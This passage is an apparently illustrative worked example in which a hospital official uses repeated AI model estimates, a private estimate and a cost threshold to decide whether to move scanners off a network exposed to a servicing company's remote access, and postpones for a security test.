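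The disagreement comes from a missing fact, so the staff check that fact, correct the brief and send it to ten new instances of each model. The new medians are 5%, 6% and 9%. The middle one is still 6%, but all three are now above the threshold. The staff stop after this one revision and keep both sets of answers.

The official compares the 6% with the private estimate of 4%. Several of the models' replies describe an attack through the company that services the scanners, a route the official hadn't considered. The official confirms that the company has remote access and accepts the higher figure.

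The hospital's security manager doesn't dispute the 6% but thinks the move would cut the risk by only a fifth, because criminals have other ways in. The threshold would then be $150,000/(1/5 × $10 million) = 7.5%, so 6% would be too low to justify the move. The staff had used 60 model calls to estimate the 6% but had accepted the figure for how much the move would cut the risk without checking it.

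The official therefore postpones the decision and pays for a security test of the routes between the scanners and the patient records. If the test supports a reduction of about a third, the official will approve the move. The file will contain the brief, all 60 replies, the private estimate, the test results, the official's reasons and the manager's objection, along with a list of events that should reopen the question, such as a change of service company or an attack on a similar hospital.
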